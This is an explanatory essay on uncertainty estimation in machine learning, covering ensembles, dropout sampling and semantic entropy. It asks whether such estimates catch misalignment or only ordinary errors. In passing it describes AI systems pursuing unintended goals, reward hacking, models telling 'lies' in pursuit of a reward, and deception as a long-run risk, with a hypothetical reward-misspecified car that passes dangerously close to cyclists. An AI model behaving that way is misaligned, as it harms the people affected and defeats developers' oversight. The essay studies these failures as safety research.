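# Whether epistemic uncertainty estimation addresses misalignment or only reliability

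## The claim that a model is safe if it knows what it does not know

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how far to trust a model's output. For example, a classifier might label a skin lesion benign but also report that the image looks unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have promoted such estimates as a safety measure for about ten years, often under the slogan that a machine should know what it does not know. "Know" here is shorthand for computing an estimate, which may be inaccurate. The argument is that a system that can detect when a task is beyond its ability can stop or call a person, and so do only the work it does well. Few people deny that this would prevent some accidents. The dispute is over whether an estimate of ignorance has any bearing on AI systems that predict the world accurately but pursue something their developers did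 not want.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), gives the example of a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a cat. The classifier's training data included no cats, and it can only answer with a breed of dog. Its scores must sum to one, so some breed will score highest, and that score can approach 100% for images far from the training data.

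The website should report high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, in this case labeled photographs of cats. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted and remains however much data the model has. The boundary between the two depends on the setup. Gal points out that a better measuring instrument can remove noise that looked irreducible. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat the distinction as a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on which class of models or inputs the modeler picks.

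Bayesian probability gives the distinction a precise form. The modeler starts with rival hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and then reweights them by how well each one predicted the data. The resulting probabilities are the posterior. To predict a new case, the modeler averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability, and this average is the posterior predictive:

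p(answer | input, data) = sum over hypotheses h of p(answer | input, h) × p(h | data)

Suppose a clinic has two hypotheses about a spot that appears on a new eye scan. Under hypothesis A, 90% of patients with the spot have a disease, and under hypothesis B, 10% do. With no data, the clinic gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, so the predicted probability that the next patient with the spot has the disease is 50%. If that patient is ill, the probability of hypothesis A rises to 0.9 and the prediction for the next patient rises to 82%. After a second ill patient, the probability of A is about 0.99 and the prediction is about 89%. If A is true, data from more patients will push the prediction toward 90% but never past it. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, because one in ten patients with the spot doesn't have the disease, for reasons the scan doesn't show.

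If the true figure is 60%, which neither hypothesis allows for, ill patients still outnumber healthy ones, so the evidence keeps favoring A and the posterior ends up almost entirely on A. The clinic then wrongly predicts 90%, with almost no epistemic uncertainty left. A posterior measures uncertainty only among the hypotheses listed, so it does not indicate when the true one is missing.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

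Every setting of a neural network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts) is a hypothesis. Nobody can compute the average over all these hypotheses, so engineers sample a few.

Gal's thesis popularized one way of sampling, which leaves dropout on after training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step to keep the network from memorizing its data. In Gal's method, the same input goes through the trained network many times, each time with different units missing, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. The method takes almost no effort to set up because it works on networks that are already trained.

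An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Engineers usually train about five networks from different random starting points. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles have outperformed the approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, likely because separate training runs reach different solutions, while dropout samples all vary around one. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. But their survey also cites 2025 work by Kirsch in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as models grew, so that nominally independent ensemble members behaved like a much smaller number of models.

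### The standard formula

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes/no question to which a model gives "yes" with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. The usual measure of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

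epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the members' p) − average of the members' H(p)

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the aleatoric part, the spread within each member's own prediction. The difference between them comes from disagreement among the members. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Smith and Gal with popularizing this formula in 2018. It is still used in practice, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) applies it to ensembles of ten networks. The following examples apply it to three ensembles of two members each.

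| Members' probability of "yes" | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The pair at 0.9 and 0.1 matches the clinic's two hypotheses before any patient came in. The 0.53 bits are also the mutual information between the true answer and the members, which means that learning the answer would remove, on average, 0.53 bits of uncertainty about which member to believe. In the clinic, one diagnosis removed that much uncertainty about the hypotheses by moving the odds from even to nine to one. The epistemic part drops to 0.21 bits after the first patient and 0.03 after the second, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.47.

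When both members predict 0.5, the total uncertainty is also 1 bit, but none of it is epistemic. Their predictions are identical, so learning the true answer would not favor either member.

The pair at 0.99 and 0.99 matters most for safety. If the correct answer is "no", both members are badly wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty is still zero. The formula uses only the members' predictions, not the correct answer, so a shared confident error gets the same score as shared knowledge.

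Statisticians have found other faults. Members at 0.6 and 0.4 lean toward opposite answers, yet the formula gives them only 0.03 bits because each prediction is already so uncertain. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several more faults, including that the measure does not peak under complete ignorance. A quick calculation shows that an ensemble whose members spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, a natural way to represent knowing nothing, scores about 0.28 bits, roughly half the score of the pair at 0.9 and 0.1. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimators perform near chance once the data contain real aleatoric noise.

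Researchers have proposed replacements that compare members pair by pair. These handle some of the awkward cases better, but they also give zero when all members agree. One proposed set of axioms for epistemic measures even requires zero once the posterior has settled on a single model, which is reasonable given the definition. So a better formula will not fix the case in the third row of the table. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) divides error into variance, which shows up as disagreement between training runs, and bias, which all runs share. The paper treats bias as just as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance, and shows that common regularization (training penalties that favor simple solutions) can distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true function.

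### Calibration and abstention

An uncertainty estimate needs to reflect how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches that frequency, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains calibration with the example of a system that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though the system would label neither as diseased. The doctor can use that difference only if the percentages are well calibrated.

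Calibration is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it is an average over many cases. If 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that prints "30%" for every scan is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the patients who have the disease from those who don't. Second, calibration holds for the kind of data on which somebody checked it. A car trained in San Francisco may have well-calibrated perception there but lose that calibration in Boston snow. Rudner and Toner point out that nothing guarantees calibration after such a change in the data (called distribution shift). Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, for instance that 95% of its predicted temperature ranges will contain the day's actual maximum. But the guarantee assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, and that assumption would not hold in any of the applications their brief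 gives as examples of likely failure.

Abstention means declining to answer or act because estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. It is called deferral when the case then passes to a person or another system for a decision. With a lower threshold, the model keeps fewer cases and should make fewer errors on them. The difference between epistemic and total uncertainty matters in practice. A cautious system should abstain for both ensembles in the table with 1 bit of total uncertainty, but collecting more data helps only with the pair at 0.9 and 0.1. Neither a threshold on total uncertainty nor one on epistemic uncertainty would lead the system to abstain for the pair at 0.99.

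### Where the safety claim came from

The section on AI safety in the first chapter of Gal's thesis covers three settings: a physician who relies on an automated scan analysis, a self-driving car, and critical systems such as power plants and high-frequency trading. The remedy is similar in each. The system reports that it is close to guessing, and the decision goes to an expert, the driver, or a slower and better model.

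In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) start from a fatal crash in which a car's perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The software passed "sky" to the planning component with no measure of uncertainty, and the car drove on. They propose that every component should pass probabilities to the next, instead of a single answer.

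The paper's main illustration is a hypothetical intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the autonomous car's path, and the vision system misses its indicator light. In a conventional pipeline, the prediction component receives the output "no indicator" and forecasts no turn. In a Bayesian pipeline, the vision system may make the same mistake, but it also passes on some probability that the light is flashing. The prediction component then gives a turn some weight, and the planner slows the car down. The paper does not replay the trailer crash, so it is unknown whether an uncertainty estimate would have flagged that trailer. It notes that existing approximations can understate uncertainty, and that recognizing when none of a model's hypotheses is right is still a research problem. The slides for the paper go further, concluding that deep learning is not enough and that safe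 autonomous vehicles need Bayesian deep learning.

Gal now leads OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group. OATML's profile of Gal describes tools that can indicate to users when they are "guessing at random", and reports their use in medicine, robotics and astronomy, and by NASA. The group's safety work has since widened. Its list of safety publications includes papers on attacking language models' safeguards, data poisoning and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It also includes work on abstention in medical question answering and on semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning.

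In its most general form, according to Rudner and Toner's CSET brief, the claim is that a system that recognizes where it is likely to fail could be useful where it works well and harmless where it does not. Rudner and Toner qualify this heavily. They find none of the several families of methods they describe fully reliable, note that the members of an ensemble may all give the same wrong answer, and warn against a false sense of confidence. A safety case would still need to establish that the system is harmless where it does not work well, which is a strong claim.

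### Four premises

The argument behind this hope needs four premises. No single author lists them this way, but the examples above depend on all four.

1. Dangerous errors happen where the model lacks knowledge.
2. The uncertainty estimate flags those cases.
3. The flag survives optimization: it still works when training or search favors outputs that the estimate rates as certain.
4. Whoever receives the flagged case can handle it.

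If all four hold, the unflagged cases are safe enough to leave to the machine.

McAllister and colleagues come close to linking danger to ignorance when they describe epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity, meaning how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. The link is plausible for perception software, because a vision system has no aims of its own and fails mostly by misreading its input. The uncertainty estimate can still miss a misreading, as the pair at 0.99 shows, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

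The premise about optimization is easy to overlook because nothing in the early examples optimizes against the estimate. A photograph of a cat does not become more misleading because the website has an uncertainty score. But suppose a developer generates a thousand candidate plans and keeps the one with the lowest estimated uncertainty. If the estimate has blind spots, this selection favors plans that fall in them.

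When Gal's car flags a case, it alerts the driver to take the wheel. McAllister and colleagues consider a car traveling at about 30 meters per second with a laser scanner that sees about 100 meters, so an object at the edge of the scanner's range is about 3.3 seconds away. If the car raises an alarm about that object, the driver has at most 3.3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, whereas a radiologist can spend hours on a doubtful scan.

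### Mistakes and wrong goals

A reliability failure is an error a system makes while pursuing the goal its developers or users intended, whereas misalignment is the pursuit of a goal that conflicts with their intentions. The car that mistook a trailer for the sky suffered a reliability failure. A car would be misaligned if, through an oversight, its training rewarded only short journeys. It might identify every cyclist correctly, predict their movements to the centimeter, and pass within a hand's width of them because that is quicker. Every component would have low epistemic uncertainty, and justifiably so. More data about cyclists would only make the car better at passing close to them.

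In this second case the argument's first premise is false, because the danger does not come from a lack of knowledge about anything the car was predicting. Gal's thesis distinguishes AI safety in its sense from research on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The thesis is about models that endanger people by mapping inputs to the wrong outputs. Citing it to support a claim about misalignment goes beyond its stated scope.

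*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), also separates mistakes from misalignment because they call for different remedies. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should drastically reduce the risk from mistakes, and severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. If that is right, a tool that dealt only with mistakes would not reduce the larger risks from misuse and misalignment.

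Some of the people who build these tools have had the same worry. Marius Hobbhahn began a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning believing it would help with AI safety, but came to doubt it. Hobbhahn's *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement in January 2022, gives three practical reasons: Bayesian versions of large networks take a lot of compute, their uncertainty estimates are not very good, and they become available years after the models that matter. It also objects in principle that being able to quantify an AGI's misalignment would not make the AGI aligned.

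A trustworthy measurement of misalignment would be very valuable, because developers could use it to decide not to release a misaligned system. Epistemic uncertainty instead measures disagreement among predictions, and the members of an ensemble can agree completely on how to bring about a bad result. Hobbhahn later noted that a system's abilities may carry over to a new situation while its goals do not, and that most academic work on robustness concerns the abilities. He expected deception and wrongly learned goals to be the largest long-run risks, and thought interpretability research (the study of a network's internal workings) was better suited to them. He guessed that fewer than 1% of alignment researchers should be working on Bayesian methods.

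Sebastian Farquhar, then a researcher at OATML, replied to Hobbhahn's post, sharing the doubts about long-term relevance and agreeing that existing approximations have big flaws. But Farquhar argued that probability theory still describes the right way to learn from evidence, that the fashion for large language models might pass, and that many of the ways an AGI could fail involve "dangerous mistaken generalization". Large language models are still in fashion. The point about generalization has held up better, because a system that learns the wrong goal from ambiguous training has, in a sense, discarded alternatives that a posterior is meant to preserve.

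Mark van der Wilk, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on vehicles, conceded in the same thread that Bayesian inference did not seem very useful at the time. Van der Wilk thought the biggest problem in alignment was working out the right question to ask. An uncertainty estimate always applies to a particular question, and in the example of the car and the cyclists, nobody had given the car the question of how much room a cyclist should get.

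Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, made the most specific objection. Kosoy wrote that quantified uncertainty might matter a good deal, because some alignment proposals rely on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors, and because control over the prior could help to encode the assumptions that a system needs in order to learn human values. Hobbhahn's own post had allowed for a similar possibility, that uncertainty about the reward might reduce misalignment. In such proposals, the uncertainty is about what people want, or whether an action would be a catastrophe, and it affects what the system does, so the case of the accurate but ruthless car does not refute them. The problem in the clinic example may still apply, though. If every hypothesis about what people want leaves out something they care about, the posterior can settle on one of them and cross the confidence threshold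 anyway.

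## Which ordinary errors uncertainty estimates catch

The safety argument depends on an uncertainty estimate that flags when a model lacks knowledge. This is easiest to test on factual questions. Because the answers are known, researchers can count the errors the estimate flags and the errors it misses, without having to determine what goal the model was pursuing.

Language models need a different method from the ensembles of classifiers described above. A classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of labels, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Few developers could afford to train five large language models just to compare them. The best-known method, semantic entropy, therefore compares several answers from one model.

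### How semantic entropy works

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a three-step method.

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to differ.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into one cluster if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) makes this judgment.
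3. The program computes the entropy of the clusters:

semantic entropy = − sum over clusters c of p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in cluster c. The main version of the method calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler version counts the answers in each cluster, which works about as well and needs no access to the model's internals. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

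The clustering matters because entropy over exact wordings would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different answers. A model that always gives the right capital of France would then look uncertain.

One of the paper's examples is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names something else. The semantic entropy is

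−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The score for ten answers is highest, at 2.30 nats, when no two agree. It depends only on cluster sizes, so it would still be 0.90 if the single odd answer were the right one. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of wrong answer a confabulation, meaning it is arbitrary and changes when the model is sampled again.

Now suppose all ten answers say G12D. They form one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten identical right answers would also score 0. The ensemble whose two members both predicted 0.99 had the same problem.

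Ten samples also give only a rough measure of a model's consistency. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will still match about 35% of the time.

The score can also be high for reasons other than ignorance. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The program put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer. A request to name any city in France would produce many clusters even if every answer were correct. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so semantic entropy measures total uncertainty about what the answer will mean.

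### What the 2024 experiments found

The main experiments covered six open models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. These models date from 2023 and are far behind current systems, so the results are best treated as historical. The researchers used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary-school arithmetic. They withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

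Across 30 combinations of six models and five datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier that used the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions.

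Farquhar and colleagues also had the system refuse the most uncertain questions and measured its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy improved, and averaged over all refusal rates, it was higher with semantic entropy than with the rival scores. As a rough illustration, suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.79. Refusing the 200 most uncertain questions removes about 130 of the 300 errors, along with about 70 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining 800 rises to about 79%, but they still include about 170 errors, more than half of the original 300.

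Semantic entropy also worked on longer text. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a program generated questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave new answers to them. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than two methods that asked the model directly whether a claim was true, though one of these was slightly more accurate once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

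This sampling takes a lot of computation because each question needs ten answers instead of one, plus up to 90 entailment checks if every answer differs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, describes such methods as strong predictors of correctness but impractical for most deployments. A variant that needs less computation estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, but it is less accurate.

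Farquhar and colleagues, whose paper did most to establish the method, place the cases closest to misalignment outside its scope. They write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They distinguish confabulations from misconceptions learned from faulty training data, from "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They add that models whose training objectives systematically produce dangerous behavior need separate handling.

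The semantic entropy paper argued that confabulations were a principal kind of error in practice, because semantic entropy, which targets confabulations, beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier was simple and may just have been weak. Later work counted the repeated errors directly.

### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that agrees in meaning with all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

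The method fails on these errors almost by definition, because the researchers picked out errors whose samples all agree. But the scores even fell below 0.5, meaning the method rated these errors as more trustworthy than a typical correct answer. This happened because some correct answers vary a little from sample to sample, while these errors hardly do.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but semantic entropy could catch a smaller share of them. None of the nine is close to the strongest models of 2026, so the trend may not hold for those. If it does hold, semantic entropy would catch fewer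 errors in a better model than the 2024 results suggest.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) measured how often models are wrong with high certainty. It found that 10% to 40% of hallucinations (fluent but false statements) were above the certainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Changing the threshold did not eliminate the problem, and many correct answers had low certainty.

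*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt in harmless ways. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Such changes produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and 9% to 43% of those errors were made with high certainty. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the high-certainty share of errors on the two datasets was 11% and 20% for one Mistral model, and 23% and 31% for the version trained to follow instructions.

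The paper calls these cases "certainty misalignment", a term unrelated to misaligned goals. These cases are evidence against the idea that errors happen where knowledge is missing. To check that the knowledge was present, Simhi and colleagues shifted the network's activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected between 13% and 21% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and at most 8% on questions it could not. The shift adds no facts, so at least some of the right answers must have been available in the network. Collecting more data about Greenland would not address this kind of error.

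Many confident errors probably occur because a model produces them the same way it produces facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, which usually helps because it gives the right answer to other questions about him. If the question is about an obscure person, the model has no association to draw on and produces something arbitrary.

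To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the part of the network that carries information about the person or thing named in the question. They classed an error as driven by association if blocking this part changed the answer probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers. About 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors were of this kind. Detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on them, against 0.86 to 0.93 on the other, arbitrary errors. Refusal training taught the model to refuse 82% of the questions that led to arbitrary errors but only 33% of those that led to errors driven by association.

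These errors were more common on popular subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects and more than a quarter of the errors there. On the least-viewed subjects, they made up only 1% of answers, and nearly every error was arbitrary. A test full of obscure questions will therefore overstate how well a detector works on the subjects people ask about most.

### Looking inside the model, or asking another one

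A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict, from a network's internal activations, whether an answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Across four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60, barely better than guessing, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy scored 0.58 and the probe scored 0.94. So activations can carry information about correctness that variation in the answers does not reveal.

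Probing a model's activations should not be treated as a solution, for several reasons. On ordinary questions, asking the model whether an answer was true worked about as well. The researchers also tested the probes on matched right and wrong answers that they supplied, rather than on answers the model wrote. And a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone did little better than chance on other datasets, scoring between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but this still requires labeled examples of the relevant kinds of error.

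This may explain why Cheang and colleagues got much worse results. They tested detectors on the models' own answers and argue that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling an association, true or false. The two papers differ in their questions, models and labels, so neither refutes the other. A developer who wants to rely on a probe would have to test it on the system's own output.

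A second model can help, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe trained on the first model. For probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, this raised the range on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a 7-billion-parameter one a little. The gain comes from differences between the models, so it would shrink if developers trained both on the same data or trained one on the other's outputs.

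*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" for an error that persists however the question is phrased or sampled. This is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in the 2024 *Nature* paper, although Gal is an author of both. The sotorasib error, which sampling again sometimes corrects, is a confabulation in the 2024 paper and a "semantic illusion" in the 2026 one. "Persistent error" is a clearer name for what the 2026 paper calls confabulation. A persistent error differs slightly from a self-consistent error, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time.

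Kim and colleagues retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. Persistent errors made up 36% of wrong answers at first. After the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, only 4% were left, and in most of the other cases the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. The seven uncertainty-based methods missed 34% of persistent errors before this change and 50% after, though results varied widely between methods.

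The detectors missed half the errors in a group that made up 4% of wrong answers, which is only about 2 in every 100 wrong answers. They also missed 36% of the errors that some rephrasing would have corrected. Those errors made up 64% of wrong answers, so the detectors missed about 23 of them in every 100 wrong answers. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model would sometimes admit uncertainty. A benchmark that counts those as detected hallucinations will overstate how well a detector finds confident errors.

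### Whether the estimates measure ignorance

Unlike semantic entropy, ensembles and Bayesian networks are meant to separate ignorance from randomness, but a growing number of papers dispute that they succeed. *Position* divides error into bias and variance, and shows how an error shared by an ensemble's members can be wrongly counted as noise.

Uncertainty estimates can misclassify an error as noise when every member of an ensemble makes it. In some ensembles, each network predicts a quantity and the variance of the noise around it, and training fits that variance to the squared errors in the data. If the true noise has a variance of 1 and every network's prediction is off by 2 in the same direction, the average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, so each network learns a noise variance of 5. The networks do not disagree, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 5 and the estimated epistemic uncertainty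 is 0, even though a better model would remove four fifths of the supposed noise. An operator who trusted these estimates would conclude that more data could not help.

The paper demonstrates this on a curve that swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten networks missed the swings. Where its predictions were worst, it estimated little epistemic uncertainty and noise that did not exist. The same thing happened on a real dataset.

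Ensembles also capture only part of the variance. Their members usually train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure that, the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ordinary ensemble's estimate was well below the spread among these 200 networks. Other methods also underestimated the spread, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the data.

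Disagreement can even disappear without the models learning anything. In a toy experiment in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained ten groups of networks on just four data points and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from 1 network to 64, the disagreement between them almost vanished, because an average of 64 independent predictions varies only an eighth as much as a single one. The larger groups agreed about the gaps between the four points even though they had no more information about those gaps than the smaller groups did.

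Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network behaves like a group of networks because it averages over many internal units, but allows for other explanations. In experiments on handwritten digits, disagreement between networks fell as they became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting large image models into smaller parts recovered some of the lost uncertainty.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found the problem in large networks trained on little data, where it would do the most harm. In theory, these networks should have the highest epistemic uncertainty, because so many settings of their weights fit the data. But when the networks were trained on small photographs, the estimates dipped there instead, both for ensembles and for dropout sampling. When the estimates were used to tell the familiar kind of photograph from images of house numbers,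 the AUROC for large networks with little data fell below 0.5, so the unfamiliar images tended to get the lower uncertainty. Small networks with a lot of data had the same fault, while large networks with a lot of data did well.

Uncertainty estimates can remain useful even when they shrink. In Kirsch's digit experiments, wider networks had lower uncertainty scores but were slightly better at picking out unfamiliar images. Such scores can still be used to rank cases, but a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. A cutoff chosen for a small model could flag almost nothing after the developer moves to a larger one.

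In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object to the two concepts themselves, and mainly to the account of them that Gal and coauthors popularized in 2016 and 2017. They point out that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several different quantities, including the spread of a model's parameters, the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, and the result of the standard formula. Someone deciding whether to collect more data wants to know how much uncertainty the data would remove, but the standard formula only estimates this, and the estimate can be far off.

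Suppose the two members of an ensemble give "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. Their average is 0.745, the total uncertainty is 0.82 bits, and the standard formula gives an epistemic part of 0.28 bits. If the member at 0.99 is right, unlimited data will reduce the uncertainty by 0.74 bits. If the member at 0.5 is right, the question is a coin flip, and unlimited data will increase the uncertainty by 0.18 bits. The formula's 0.28 is the average of these two changes, counting the increase as negative. The example is a favorable case because it assumes that one of the members is right.

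Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that estimating a model's uncertainty is not a general substitute for checking its predictions against a person, a sensor or some other reference. A safety argument needs such a check.

### Judging an estimate by the decisions it improves

An uncertainty estimate that measures ignorance badly might still lead to better decisions, but the usual evaluation metrics are a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.8 for identifying the errors. Detector A gives eight of the errors its highest uncertainty scores and the other two its lowest. Detector B gives 18 correct answers its highest scores, followed by all ten errors.

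| Answers refused | Errors left with detector A | Errors left with detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 |

The AUROC does not distinguish the two detectors, but detector A is far better if the operator can refuse only ten answers. If a single error would be a disaster and 28 refusals are acceptable, only detector B is adequate.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) make this point mathematically in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They prove that, for yes/no decisions such as whether to treat a patient, the standard calibration error does not rank models by the value of the decisions they support. Neither does the area under the retention curve, which summarizes performance over many refusal rates, much as the accuracy measure in the *Nature* study does. Plain accuracy ranks models correctly only if missing a disease is exactly as harmful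 as treating a healthy person.

The researchers also tested the scores on a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it delivers too much or too little. The farm should bid only when its forecast is certain enough. They ranked forecasting models by each score and by the money the models would have earned, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement was −0.24 for calibration error, so models that looked better calibrated tended to earn less. The researchers' own scores, which average over a plausible range of costs, did best at 0.16. Because that agreement is still weak, and was negative on some test samples, the test is better evidence against the usual scores than for the new ones.

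### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone reviewing a system that relies on an uncertainty estimate can ask its developers for the following.

- A count of the wrong answers that get through at the threshold the system will actually use. This means checking a random sample of unflagged answers against the facts. If 3,000 of them contain no error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A clean sample of 300 supports only 1 in 100.
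- Separate results for errors that the model repeats. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases of each question are enough to sort errors fairly reliably into those that persist and those that some rephrasing corrects. Answers in which the model admits uncertainty belong in a group of their own.
- Test questions about popular subjects and common misconceptions, as well as obscure facts.
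- A measurement of bias that does not use the estimate. *Position* recommends data held back from training, or expert knowledge, and advises treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.
- A comparison with at least one other method, preferably one that uses a model from a different family, and the number of errors that all the methods missed.
- A new test, with a new threshold, whenever the developer changes the model's size or its training.
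- The assumed costs of a missed error and of a needless refusal, with results for the case in which a missed error costs ten times as much as the developers expect.

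## Why a confidently pursued wrong goal can go unflagged

Most uncertainty estimates fail to flag a factual error that a model repeats, and they could miss a wrong goal for the same reason. A model that pursues a goal competently acts toward it in much the same way each time, so there may be no disagreement between its attempts for an estimate to detect. Whether there is depends on how much of the model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

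### Bias and variance

Suppose a system should output a certain target number, and an engineer runs it many times. The average squared error is the sum of two terms:

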